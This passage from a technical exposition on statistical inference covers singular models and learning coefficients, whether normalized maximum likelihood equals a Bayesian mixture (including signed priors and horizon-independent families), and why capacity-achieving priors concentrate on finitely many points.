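The reference prior also depends on the quantity of interest. If that quantity is the standardised mean φ = μ/σ, the construction gives a prior on φ and σ proportional to 1/(σ√(1 + φ²/2)), which is not equivalent to the prior 1/σ on μ and σ. *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) adds that, with more parameters, the prior can also depend on how the analyst groups and orders the nuisance parameters. A model can therefore have many reference priors, but it has only one NML distribution for each horizon.

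### Singular models

In a *singular* model, different parameter values can give the same distribution, and the determinant of the Fisher information is zero at some or all parameter values. Suppose each observation is a pair of independent normal measurements with standard deviation 1 and means a and ab, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. If a = 0, both means are zero whatever b is, so the data carry no information about b. The determinant is a², which is zero at a = 0. The same thing happens in a neural network when a hidden unit's output weight is zero, because its input weights then have no effect.

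At a singular parameter, the likelihood does not form a bell curve in every direction, so Laplace's method fails. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) explains that BIC, which relies on that approximation, is generally wrong in such models. Sumio Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that a Bayesian mixture's expected log loss exceeds that of the true distribution by

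λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

Here λ is the *learning coefficient* and m its multiplicity. For small ε, the parameters whose Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is at most ε have a total prior weight roughly proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1). After n observations, the parameters with divergence below about 1/n contribute most of the mixture's probability, and minus the logarithm of their prior weight gives the formula.

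In a regular model these parameters fill an ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a simple singular case in which the divergence is zero along two crossing lines. If the divergence equals a²b² on our square, then λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and 5.6% of the parameters have a divergence below 0.0001. In the regular case a² + b², λ = 1 and m = 1, and only 0.008% of the parameters do.

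*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) emphasises that the geometry around the singular parameters determines how a model learns, even though those parameters may have zero volume. It also notes that λ depends on the true distribution and the prior as well as on the model. In the example with means a and ab, a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2 if the true a is zero and λ = 1 otherwise. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the corresponding expansion for the log loss on the observed data, in which the last term is random but bounded in probability.

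Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* compares two kinds of prior when the model contains the truth. If the prior density is positive everywhere, λ is at most d/2. Jeffreys' prior is zero at the singular parameters, and its λ is at least d/2. For a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, d/2 is 30. If two hidden units can represent the truth, a positive prior has λ of at most 13.5, while Jeffreys' prior has λ = 30. Watanabe concludes that positive priors are better for prediction, but Jeffreys' prior may be more likely to identify the true model.

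### Description length in singular models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a two-part code whose redundancy is also λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, up to a term that stays bounded in probability. The sender picks from a finite grid of distributions spaced about 1/n apart in divergence. A distribution gets a shorter codeword if more of the parameter space lies close to it. The proof assumes independent observations with finitely many possible values, a true distribution inside the model, and probabilities that stay above a fixed positive minimum.

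Their experiments measured how far they could compress the parameters of trained networks, not the length of a code for data. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, taken at many stages of training. For each, they rounded the parameters to increasingly coarse grids and recorded the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. They compared this number with an estimate of the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around the trained parameters.

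Models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer grids, and straight-line fits over much of training had an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimate tracks compressibility, but weaker evidence for the formula behind it. Urdshals and colleagues' informal argument predicts a straight line for the number of bits per parameter, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, but they report a straight line for the number of intervals. These two relationships are hard to distinguish over a narrow range. They also caution that the estimates are sensitive to tuning and that nobody knows the true coefficients of large language models.

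### Do NML and the mixture still agree?

NML depends only on the set of distributions in the model, because it uses the best fit to each data set, regardless of how many parameter values produce that fit. In the example with means a and ab, the possible pairs of means form two triangles that meet at (0, 0), with a total area of 2. The Shtarkov integral is about n/π for large n, so NML's regret is log n plus a constant on every data set, including those whose best fit has a = 0.

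Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to |a|, spreads its weight evenly over the triangles. A uniform prior on a and b concentrates its weight near the point where they meet. In effect it applies a luckiness function proportional to 1/|a|, which is infinite at the singularity. For 10,000 observations, the regrets in nats are:

| Predictor | Sample averages 0 and 0 | Sample averages 0.8 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
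| NML | 8.12 | 8.12 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 8.76 | 8.07 |
| Mixture, uniform prior on a and b | 4.51 | 8.54 |

NML and the Jeffreys mixture agree in the leading term, log n. At the singularity they differ by a constant that approaches log 2, because half of the bell curve around (0, 0) lies outside the triangles. The mixture with the uniform prior has a regret of only ½ log n plus a constant at the singularity, but it does worse than NML when the averages are 0.8 and 0. So in this example a small λ describes how much a forecaster gains if the truth happens to be singular, but it doesn't lower the worst case.

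This example is unusually simple, since its distributions fill an ordinary region of the plane. The main condition for Rissanen's formula was that maximum likelihood estimates follow the central limit theorem. They need not do so in neural networks and mixtures of normal distributions, so the leading term of NML's regret could be different in those models.

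## Is normalized maximum likelihood ever exactly Bayesian?

The minimax redundancy problem always leads to a Bayesian mixture or a limit of mixtures. Shtarkov's theorem gives no comparable reason for NML to be one, since the regret problem involves no distribution over θ, but NML sometimes equals a mixture exactly. A forecaster who knows the horizon, meaning the number of observations, needs only a prior that reproduces NML at that horizon, while one who doesn't needs a single prior that reproduces it at every horizon. For coin tosses, there seems to be a suitable prior for each horizon, but no prior works for both two tosses and three.

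### Exact priors for a few tosses

With a symmetric Beta(a, a) prior, the mixture for two tosses gives HH probability

(a + 1)/(2(2a + 1)),

which matches NML's 0.4 when a = 1/3. By symmetry the other three sequences then match as well, so NML for two tosses is exactly the mixture with a Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior. This prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Jeffreys' prior, which has a = 1/2. For three tosses, the mixture gives HHH probability (a + 2)/(4(2a + 1)), and matching NML's 9/26 requires a = 8/23, or about 0.348.

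The prior has to change with the horizon because NML's forecasts depend on the horizon, while a fixed prior gives heads on the first two tosses the same probability however many tosses follow. Under NML, this probability is 0.4 with a horizon of two tosses, 31/78 ≈ 0.397 with three and about 0.381 with 100. As the horizon grows, it tends to 0.375, the value under Jeffreys' prior.

With four tosses, no Beta prior reproduces normalized maximum likelihood exactly. The maximized likelihood is 1 for a sequence of four heads, 27/256 for one with three heads and a tail, and 1/16 for one with two of each. A Beta(a, a) prior matches the ratio of the first two values only if a is about 0.354, and the ratio of the last two only if a is about 0.455. Other priors do reproduce it, including one that puts weight 0.184 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1, 0.214 on each of θ = 0.146 and θ = 0.854, and 0.204 on θ =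 1/2.

### Priors with negative weights

In their 2014 paper, Barron and colleagues prove that many other models have an exact match if we allow negative weights. Suppose that the data have a *sufficient statistic* T with M possible values. This means that p(x | θ) is the probability of T's value under θ, times a factor that doesn't involve θ. For n coin tosses, T is the number of heads and M = n + 1. Suppose also that the model contains M distributions, with parameters θ₁, …, θ_M, under which the distributions of T are linearly independent. Then there are weights W₁, …, W_M, possibly negative, such that the hindsight fit of every sequence x is

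m(x) = Σ W_k p(x | θ_k), summing over k.

To prove this, we write the distribution of T under each θ_k as a list of M numbers. The M lists are linearly independent, so they span M-dimensional space, and some linear combination of them equals the list of the highest probabilities the model can give to each value of T. Multiplying both sides by the factor that doesn't depend on θ gives the formula for m(x). Summing both sides over all sequences shows that the weights add up to the Shtarkov sum C. Dividing the weights by C therefore makes them sum to one and reproduce NML.

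For the coin, the distributions of T at any n + 1 different values of θ are linearly independent. If they were dependent, some expression Σ c_h θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, with coefficients c_h not all zero, would be zero at all n + 1 values. But this expression is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n, so it has at most n roots.

The four priors below reproduce NML for two tosses. The last column shows the probability each would assign to HHTT in four tosses, where NML assigns 0.019.

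| Prior | P(HH) | P(HT) | P(HHTT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 on θ = 0, 1/2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Weight 1/2 on each of θ = 0.113 and 0.887 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Weights 7.5, −14, 7.5 on θ = 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.011 |

The signed prior in the last row uses three nearly fair coins. None of them produces HH with probability above 0.36, so no ordinary average of them can reach 0.4. The negative weight on the fair coin lets the mixture reach 0.4, but it does not express a belief about fair coins. Barron and colleagues stress that the negative weights apply only to the unobservable parameter and that the probabilities of data remain non-negative. This holds only up to the horizon. With four tosses, the same prior gives HHTT a negative probability.

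Up to the horizon, forecasting works as it does with an ordinary prior. After one head, we multiply each weight by its θ to get 3, −7 and 4.5, then rescale them to sum to one, which gives 6, −14 and 9. The probability of another head is then 6 × 0.4 − 14 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is exactly NML's forecast.

This can make NML much faster to use. For 40 tosses, the direct sum over continuations can have 2³⁹, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹, terms. Once we have the weights, the probability of any opening stretch of data is a sum of 41 terms, because the opening's probability under each coin is a simple product. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, since for coins we could also shorten the direct sum by grouping the continuations by their number of heads. M can also be large. For example, 100 rolls of a die have almost 100 million possible sets of counts.

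The choice of grid can determine whether all the weights are positive. Barron and colleagues first solved for the weights on evenly spaced coins, θ = 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. For five tosses all the weights were positive, but from ten tosses on some were negative. The largest weights were in the hundreds for 20 tosses and in the tens of millions for 40. A forecast is then a small difference between huge numbers, so rounding errors could easily swamp it. They then placed the coins at θ = sin²(kπ/2n) for k = 0, …, n, so that Jeffreys' prior gives equal probability to each interval between neighbouring coins. With this grid, all the weights were positive for 5, 10, 20 and 40 tosses. They were also nearly equal, except that the weights at the two ends were larger when there were many tosses. Negative weights may therefore only reflect a poor choice of grid.

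In another computation, they let an algorithm choose both the positions and the weights, but allowed no negative weights. A symmetric prior on about n/2 points should then be enough, because it has as many free quantities as there are equations. For two tosses, this gives the two-point prior in the table. For up to 500 tosses, NML never gave a sequence more than 1.001 times the mixture's probability. This is good numerical evidence, but not a proof, that NML for the coin is a mixture under an ordinary prior at each horizon.

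### Models that no ordinary prior can match

For some models, negative weights are unavoidable. Barron and colleagues give an example with a single observation, three possible outcomes and three distributions:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Third distribution | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |
| NML | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

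Every outcome has a hindsight fit of 1/2, so NML gives each a probability of 1/3. The only weights on the three distributions that reproduce this are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3. An ordinary prior can't work, because all three distributions give outcome 2 a probability of at least 3/7, so any average of them gives it more than 1/3.

We can also calculate the smallest worst-case regret that an ordinary prior can achieve here. If outcome 2 has probability at least 3/7, then at least one of outcomes 1 and 3 has probability at most 2/7, and the regret on that outcome is at least log(7/4) ≈ 0.560 nats. A prior that puts all its weight on the third distribution achieves this bound. NML's regret is log(3/2) ≈ 0.405 nats, which is lower by 0.154.

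Even a signed prior cannot always reproduce NML. Take the earlier example of a coin whose result is replaced by a blank half the time. For one observation, heads, tails and blank all have a hindsight fit of 1/2, so NML again gives each outcome probability 1/3. But a blank has probability 1/2 under every θ, and therefore under every mixture whose weights total one, even if some are negative. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires three linearly independent distributions, and this model has only two. Barron and colleagues suggest signed mixtures as an alternative to the enlarged models of Takeuchi and Barron. For the coin with blanks, this alternative fails at every horizon n, because every such mixture gives the sequences without blanks a total probability of 2⁻ⁿ, while NML gives them more.

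### One prior for every horizon

A forecaster who doesn't know how many observations there will be can use *sequential NML*, which treats each observation as though it were the last. It gives each possible next observation a probability proportional to the maximized likelihood of the data so far together with that observation. Like conditional NML, it may need some initial data before its forecasts are well defined.

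For the coin, sequential NML is not a Bayesian mixture of coins, because it gives different probabilities to different orderings of the same results. It gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss and 0.8 after one head, so HH has probability 0.4 and HT has probability 0.1. After HH, a tail has probability 4/31, so HHT has probability 0.4 × 4/31 ≈ 0.052. After HT, heads and tails are equally likely, so HTH has probability 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.050. Any Bayesian mixture of coins would give HHT and HTH the same probability, because each coin does.

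Probabilities that don't depend on the order of the data are *exchangeable*. Hedayati and Bartlett (2012), in *Exchangeability Characterizes Optimality of Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Prediction*, prove that sequential NML is minimax exactly when it is exchangeable, and for exponential families they tie this to Jeffreys' prior. Hedayati and Bartlett, in *The Optimality of Jeffreys Prior for Online Density Estimation*, extend the result to models of independent observations whose maximum likelihood estimates are approximately normal in large samples. If the Fisher information and the likelihood are continuous in θ, and the initial data make all the forecasts well defined, the following statements are equivalent:

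- Some prior reproduces conditional NML at every horizon.
- Jeffreys' prior reproduces conditional NML at every horizon.
- Conditional NML and sequential NML agree at every horizon.
- Sequential NML is exchangeable once the initial data are fixed.

A short proof shows that sequential NML has minimax regret if the probability it gives a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the observations. That probability is a product with one factor per observation, and the last factor is the hindsight fit of the whole sequence divided by a number that depends only on the earlier data. The hindsight fit cancels in the regret, so the regret doesn't depend on the last observation. If order doesn't matter, any observation after the initial data could have come last, so the regret doesn't depend on any of them and is constant. Only conditional NML has constant regret, so sequential NML must be the same as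 conditional NML in this case.

Conversely, suppose that some prior reproduces conditional NML at every horizon. The forecasts then don't depend on the horizon, so each one is the same as if the next observation were the last. They are therefore the forecasts of sequential NML, which must be exchangeable in this case because a Bayesian mixture of independent observations is exchangeable. The prior must be Jeffreys' because the forecasts stay the same however distant the horizon, and the large-sample behaviour of NML leads to that prior.

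### The three exact families

Conditional NML, sequential NML and Jeffreys' prior all give the same forecasts when the times between events follow an exponential distribution with unknown mean μ. Jeffreys' prior is then proportional to 1/μ. The probability density of n waiting times with total S is μ⁻ⁿ exp(−S/μ), which is largest at μ = S/n, where it is proportional to S⁻ⁿ. Integrating this maximum over the last waiting time gives a constant times T⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, where T is the total of the first n − 1 times. A horizon of n − 1 gives the same function up to a constant, so the forecasts don't depend on the horizon. After one waiting time x₁, all three give the next waiting time x the density x₁/(x₁ + x)².

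Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, determine which one-parameter exponential families behave this way. There are only three:

| Family | Typical use | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with known variance | Measurements with an unknown mean | Constant |
| Gamma with known shape | Waiting times | Proportional to mean² |
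| Tweedie of order 3/2 | Totals of a random number of random amounts | Proportional to mean^(3/2) |

A Tweedie observation of order 3/2 could be a day's total insurance claims. The number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, their sizes follow an exponential one, and the expected number rises in proportion to the average size. The total is exactly zero on days with no claims.

The list also covers models that we get by applying a smooth one-to-one function to the observations. The Pareto family with a known minimum qualifies, for example, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable, measured from the logarithm's minimum, is exponential. The Rayleigh and Lévy families qualify in the same way, but the coin and the Poisson family are not on the list.

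The proof starts from an integral. In an exponential family, the ratio of p(x | θ) to the hindsight fit is exp[−nD(θ̂‖θ)], where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter and D is the divergence for one observation. The mixture with Jeffreys' prior has the same regret on all data exactly when

∫ exp[−nD(θ̂‖θ)] √I(θ) dθ

has the same value for every possible θ̂. For two coin tosses, it is 1.178 at θ̂ = 1 and 1.571 at θ̂ = 1/2, so the condition fails.

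For the normal mean, divergence depends only on the distance between the two means and the Fisher information is constant, so changing θ̂ just shifts the integrand. In the gamma family, divergence depends only on the ratio of the means, and changing θ̂ rescales the integrand without changing the integral. In the Tweedie case, a change of variable turns the integrand into exp[−(t − a/t)²], where a depends on θ̂ and t runs over the positive numbers. Its integral is √π/2 for every a.

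The property no longer holds if the parameter is restricted, because the limits cut off part of the bell curve when θ̂ is near them. The theorem therefore requires the full range of parameter values.

### Why no other family works

To rule out everything else, Bartlett and colleagues expand the integral in powers of 1/n. Write σ for the standard deviation of one observation as a function of its mean, and σ′ and σ″ for the first and second derivatives. The expansion begins

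√(2π/n) × [1 + (σ′² + 3σσ″)/(12n) + …].

The leading term is Laplace's approximation, which is the same for every θ̂. For the whole integral to be constant at all large n, σ′² + 3σσ″ must be constant. For the coin, this expression is −3 at θ̂ = 0.5 and −6.6 at θ̂ = 0.1. This difference explains why the Jeffreys mixture's regret for 100 tosses is slightly higher with 10 heads (2.534 nats) than with 50 (2.531). For the Poisson family, the expression is −1/(2μ), where μ is the mean, so that family also fails the condition.

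The differential equation still has solutions that don't make the full integral constant. Bartlett and colleagues eliminate them with the next term in the expansion, which leaves two possibilities:

- σ is a linear function of the mean, so the variance is the square of a linear function. This gives the normal family if σ is constant and the gamma family, up to shifting and rescaling, if it is not.
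- σ′² + 3σσ″ = 0, which means that σ^(4/3) is a linear function of the mean. This gives the Tweedie family of order 3/2, or the normal family again if σ is constant.

The list is complete because the variance, as a function of the mean, determines an exponential family.

None of the three families has a finite Shtarkov integral, so the agreement begins only after at least one observation. For a one-parameter exponential family with finite parametric complexity, NML forecasts therefore always depend on the horizon. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that this holds for models in general, but there are exceptions. For example, if we know that a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, NML gives all heads and all tails probability 1/2 each at every horizon, as does a prior with equal weights.

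Less is known about models with several parameters. If independent models each have the property, so does their combination. Apart from such combinations, the only examples Bartlett and colleagues know of are normal models with unknown mean and overall scale. In these models, conditional NML agrees with Jeffreys' joint prior and not with the reference prior.

### Coin tossing without a horizon

One response to these results is to insist on horizon-free, exchangeable forecasts and give up exact minimax regret at any particular horizon. Harremoës argues for this from coding theory, on the grounds that codewords have whole-number lengths, so a code length such as 2.3 bits makes sense only as an average over ever longer blocks of symbols. Every data sequence should therefore be treated as the possible start of a longer one, and the forecasts for different lengths should be consistent. For exponential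 families, if consistent forecasts depend on past data only through the sum of the observations, they must come from a prior, which may be improper. Requiring asymptotic minimax regret for data whose average settles inside the parameter range then leaves only Jeffreys' prior.

This is a reasonable case for Jeffreys' prior when more data might arrive. It is less persuasive for a sender compressing a fixed file, because the sender knows how much data there is, and rounding up the code length of the whole file adds at most one bit.

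For the coin, the extra worst-case regret from ignoring the horizon does not shrink to zero as the sequence gets longer. Watanabe and Roos (2015), in *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret by Horizon-Dependent and Horizon-Independent Strategies*, prove that no horizon-free predictor is asymptotically minimax for independent observations with finitely many outcomes and unknown probabilities. This confirms a conjecture they made with Myllymäki in 2013. Their result for other models is weaker and depends on an assumption about how much NML changes with the horizon.

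At least for a single coin, the Jeffreys mixture and sequential NML have only slightly more worst-case regret than NML. The Jeffreys mixture's worst regret stays about 0.35 nats above the minimax value, and for sequential NML the known bound on the excess is ½(1 − log(π/2)) ≈ 0.27 nats. In the 2013 paper, Watanabe and colleagues also measured the regret of a version that looks k tosses ahead instead of one, with k up to 1,000, on a sequence that alternates between the two outcomes. Looking further ahead reduced the regret, but for each k the excess over NML still grew with the length of the sequence.

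A forecaster who knows the horizon can let the prior depend on it. A Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Minimax Optimality in Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss with Parametric Constant Experts*, studies a natural candidate, the "NML prior". This prior converges to Jeffreys' prior as the horizon grows, but it need not be optimal at any given horizon. The thesis also looks for an exactly optimal prior for n coin tosses but leaves the problem unsolved.

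## Which prior is optimal when data are scarce?

For two coin tosses, the capacity-achieving prior puts all its weight on coins with heads probability 0, 1/2 and 1, whereas Jeffreys' prior is a smooth density. A forecaster who assumes the model is correct and knows the number of tosses in advance can't achieve a lower worst-case redundancy than the capacity-achieving prior gives. In other models too, when data are limited, the optimal prior for a continuous parameter nearly always puts all its weight on a finite set of points.

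### Why the weight sits on isolated points

A capacity-achieving prior has weight only where the redundancy of its mixture equals the capacity, which is also the highest value the redundancy takes. So we need to count how often the redundancy curve can touch its maximum. For n tosses and a mixture b,

redundancy at θ = n[θ log θ + (1 − θ) log(1 − θ)] − Σ p(x | θ) log b(x).

The sum is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n, because each p(x | θ) is. The second derivative of the square bracket is 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. Differentiating the whole curve twice and multiplying by θ(1 − θ) therefore gives another polynomial of degree at most n. This polynomial equals n at θ = 0, so it isn't zero everywhere and therefore has at most n roots.

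The curve can thus switch between bending upwards and bending downwards at most n times. It bends upwards near both ends, and each interior peak requires two switches, so there are at most n/2 interior peaks. Adding the two ends gives the upper bound that Favano and colleagues prove, 2 + n/2 points, rounded down. For one, two and three tosses, the bound equals the exact number of points: 2, 3 and 3.

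Measurements have infinitely many possible values, so the sum is no longer a polynomial. Mattingly and colleagues instead use the more general fact that, with finite data, the redundancy is an *analytic* function of the parameter, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. An analytic function that takes the same value at infinitely many points of a closed, bounded interval must be constant.

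Suppose, for example, we measure the mean of a normal distribution, which lies between −A and A. If the redundancy equalled the capacity at infinitely many points of this interval, it would equal the capacity for every real mean. But the redundancy grows without limit as the mean moves far outside the interval, because the mixture gives a tiny density to the data such a mean produces. The optimal prior must therefore put all its mass on finitely many points.

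The argument fails if the curve is constant, which happens when the model has an exact continuous symmetry. Mattingly and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed measurement wrapped around a circle, so that both the parameter and the data are angles. A uniform prior then makes the mixture uniform too, so the redundancy is the same at every angle. The uniform prior is optimal in this case at any sample size.

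The bounded normal mean shows how the points change as data accumulate. Engineers call this problem the amplitude-constrained Gaussian channel. Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, prove that two points are optimal until A reaches about 1.666 standard deviations, three until 2.907 and four until 4.021. Averaging n measurements divides the standard deviation by √n. If the mean lies between −1 and 1 and each measurement has standard deviation 1, the optimal priors are therefore as follows:

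| Measurements | Points in the optimal prior |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −1 and 1 |
| 3 to 8 | −1, 0 and 1 |
| 9 to 16 | −1, 1 and one point on each side of 0 |

With four measurements, the point at 0 has a weight of only 0.138. By nine measurements, it has split into two points at about ±0.13, with a total weight of 0.294. The number of points hardly affects the information at first. With nine measurements, the best three-point prior gives 0.8810 nats and the optimal four-point prior gives 0.8814.

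According to *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (2026), the number of points can increase by at most one at a time as A grows, and the extra point always comes from the centre. Nobody has proved that the number never falls.

### How many points does the coin need?

To prove that the coin's optimal prior is unique, Favano and colleagues note that all optimal priors have the same mixture, and that the redundancy curve of this mixture touches the capacity at no more than n + 1 values of θ. The distributions of the number of heads at n + 1 different values are linearly independent, as in the construction of signed priors for NML, so only one set of weights on those values can produce the mixture. The optimal prior is also symmetric, because swapping heads and tails gives an optimal prior, which must be the same one.

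The optimal prior for θ, a coin's probability of heads, always includes θ = 0 and θ = 1. If its smallest θ were above 0, lowering that value slightly would increase the mutual information. A coin with θ = 1 can produce only one sequence, so the capacity is minus the logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to all heads.

The number of points also has a lower bound. If a coin has weight w in the prior, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that this coin gives it, so the redundancy at that coin is at most log(1/w). Since this redundancy must equal the capacity C, no weight can exceed e^(−C), and the prior needs at least e^C points. For many tosses, this lower bound is about 0.76√n. With 100 tosses, the two bounds put the number of points between 8 and 52.

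Baniasadi, Favano and colleagues (2026) raise the lower bound on the number of points in the optimal prior to the order of √(n log log n) in *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs*. They compare the optimal mixture with the Jeffreys mixture. Jeffreys' prior is uniform on the scale φ = 2 arcsin √θ, so the average of cos kφ is zero for every whole number k ≥ 1. A prior with K points can't make all these averages zero for k up to about 2K. Tossing the coin n times shrinks this departure from uniformity by a factor of roughly exp(−4K²/n), but some of it remains in the distribution of the data.

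The optimal mixture approaches the Jeffreys mixture, and their bound on the distance between the two shrinks like 1/log n. The unevenness has to shrink at least as fast, which requires K to be at least of order √(n log log n). This advance is only theoretical, because with the constants Baniasadi and colleagues give, which they did not try to optimise, the new expression is zero until n exceeds about 10¹⁴¹⁹.

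### The three-quarters law

The true growth rate probably lies well inside these bounds. Abbott and Machta (2017), in *A Scaling Law From Discrete to Continuous Solutions of Channel Capacity Problems*, conjecture that for a prior with K points,

information ≈ ¾ log K

when K is large. If the data could always identify the right point, the information could be as high as log K. The factor of ¾ means that neighbouring points become harder to tell apart as their number grows.

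For the coin, the information grows like ½ log n, so the law implies that K grows like n^(2/3). In the original paper, ¾ is the coefficient of log K, and the number of points for a single well-measured parameter also grows as n^(2/3). Favano and colleagues misstate the conjecture as n^(3/4) in their literature review. In their own calculations, for up to 350 tosses, a coefficient of ¾ fits best, but they warn that this may be too few tosses to reveal the limiting behaviour.

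Abbott and Machta derive the law from a normal measurement with standard deviation 1 and a mean in a long interval of length L. If the points of the prior are a distance a apart, the mixture density has a slight ripple, which reduces the information by about exp(−4π²/a²). Closer spacing always reduces this loss, but the gain soon becomes negligible. The loss is 0.012 nats for a = 3, 0.00005 for a = 2 and 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ for a = 1.

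The spacing at the ends of the interval stays wide however long the interval is. The second point is about 2.72 standard deviations from the end, and the third is about 2.17 further in. From there the spacing narrows only gradually, because changes in spacing also produce ripples. If ρ is the number of points per unit length at distance x from the end, balancing the two losses makes ρ²ρ′ roughly constant. Then ρ grows like x^(1/3), and the total number of points in an interval of length L is proportional to L^(4/3). For the coin, the interval is π√n standard deviations long, so the number of points grows like n^(2/3).

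In the middle of the range, the spacing between the optimal prior's points, relative to the precision of the data, shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many tosses. Near the ends, this relative spacing doesn't shrink at all. When n is large, the coin next to the two-tailed one lands heads about 2.5 times on average in n tosses, and its weight is 0.63 times that of the two-tailed coin. Jeffreys' prior therefore describes the optimal prior well in the interior, but never its first few points.

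The derivation is heuristic, and the proved results are weaker. *Super-Linear Growth of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (2025) shows that the number of points for a bounded normal mean grows faster than L, which is consistent with the law. The best upper bound that Liu and colleagues report is quadratic in L.

The exact number of points may not matter for forecasting. A theorem in *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* (2026) implies that on the order of L√(log L) points are enough to come within any fixed distance of the capacity. For large L, this is fewer than L^(4/3).

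### How scarce data select simpler models

With one bounded parameter and few data, the optimal prior puts its weight at the ends of the range. With several parameters, the ends become the edges of the parameter space, where one or more parameters take extreme values. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) emphasises that these edges are usually simpler models themselves. For instance, classical mechanics lies on the edge where quantum effects vanish from a larger theory.

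Mattingly and colleagues study a radioactive source that contains equal amounts of two isotopes with unknown decay rates k₁ and k₂. A detector measures the radiation at two times, the second about 2.7 times as late as the first. The expected reading at time t is

½(e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)),

and each reading has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The possible pairs of expected readings fill a long, thin region of the plane. One of its edges contains the cases with equal decay rates. On the other two, one isotope either never decays or decays immediately. Jeffreys' prior is uniform over the area of the region, whatever σ is.

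The optimal prior depends on the noise σ. With very noisy readings, it has two points, one at the corner where neither isotope decays and one at the corner where both decay immediately. As the noise falls, points first appear along the edge with equal rates, then along the other edges and finally in the interior. One parameter matters at about σ = 1/7 and both at about σ = 1/50. Averaging repeated readings can reduce the noise from 1/7 to 1/50, but this takes about 50 times as much data, which Mattingly and colleagues compare to having a year's data instead of a week's.

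For σ = 1/10, the expected information in nats is:

| Prior | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Optimal prior | 1.630 |
| Equal decay rates, uniform along the edge | 1.418 |
| Both rates free, Jeffreys' prior | 1.296 |
| Three corners only | 1.098 |
| One isotope never decays, uniform along the edge | about 0.85 |

Forcing the two rates to be equal thus gives more expected information than leaving both free under Jeffreys' prior, even though the restricted model contains fewer distributions. Jeffreys' prior is uniform over the region's area, so it puts little weight on the two ends, where the region is narrowest. But the data differ most between those ends. The equal-rates edge runs the full length of the region, and a uniform prior along it puts more weight on the ends.

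The optimal prior therefore simplifies the model before the data are seen, based only on the expected noise and the amount of data. The result may not be a single simpler model, because the prior's weight may be spread over several edges.

### Jeffreys' prior in models with many parameters

Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, extend the example to as many as 26 decay rates. The expected reading is the average of the exponentials. Every model has the same 26 readings between times 1 and 5, with normal noise of σ = 0.1, so only the number of parameters changes. For each model, Abbott and Machta compare the optimal prior with Jeffreys' prior and with a log-normal prior, a common choice for positive quantities.

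Beyond three decay rates, adding more hardly changes the information under the optimal prior. Under Jeffreys' prior, the information falls steeply and is below one bit (0.69 nats) with 26 parameters. It also falls under the log-normal prior, but more slowly.

With 26 parameters, Jeffreys' prior can give a posterior whose mean prediction is far from the data. For one set of readings, it is more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit. That distance combines all 26 readings, so a typical reading is off by about four standard deviations. The worst-case redundancy under Jeffreys' prior is also more than 500 bits above the expected information, whereas the two are equal under the optimal prior.

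The cause is that Jeffreys' prior is proportional to volume in the full parameter space, while data can constrain only a few combinations of the parameters well. The prior's weight along a well-constrained direction therefore depends on how wide the model is in all the directions that the data hardly constrain.

Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a cone. It is 50 standard deviations long in one direction and at most one standard deviation wide in 25 others, which taper to zero at one end. The volume of a slice at distance θ from the tip is proportional to θ²⁵, so the thinner half of the cone holds only (1/2)²⁶ of the volume, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the measured value of θ is 10, the posterior mean is about 12.1, although the data give almost no information about the 25 thin directions. If the widths were constant, the posterior mean would not shift in this way.

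More data would eventually solve the problem, since repeating the experiment M times makes every direction √M times as long, measured in standard deviations. But Abbott and Machta point out that scientific models commonly have parameter combinations that affect the data only 10⁻¹⁰ times as much as the most important one. Measuring these to the same precision would require 10²⁰ repetitions.

This does not contradict the large-sample theorems for Jeffreys' prior, which either fix the number of parameters or let it grow slowly with the sample size. The experiment tests only Jeffreys' joint prior, not the staged reference priors of Berger and Bernardo, and how those would perform here is an open question.

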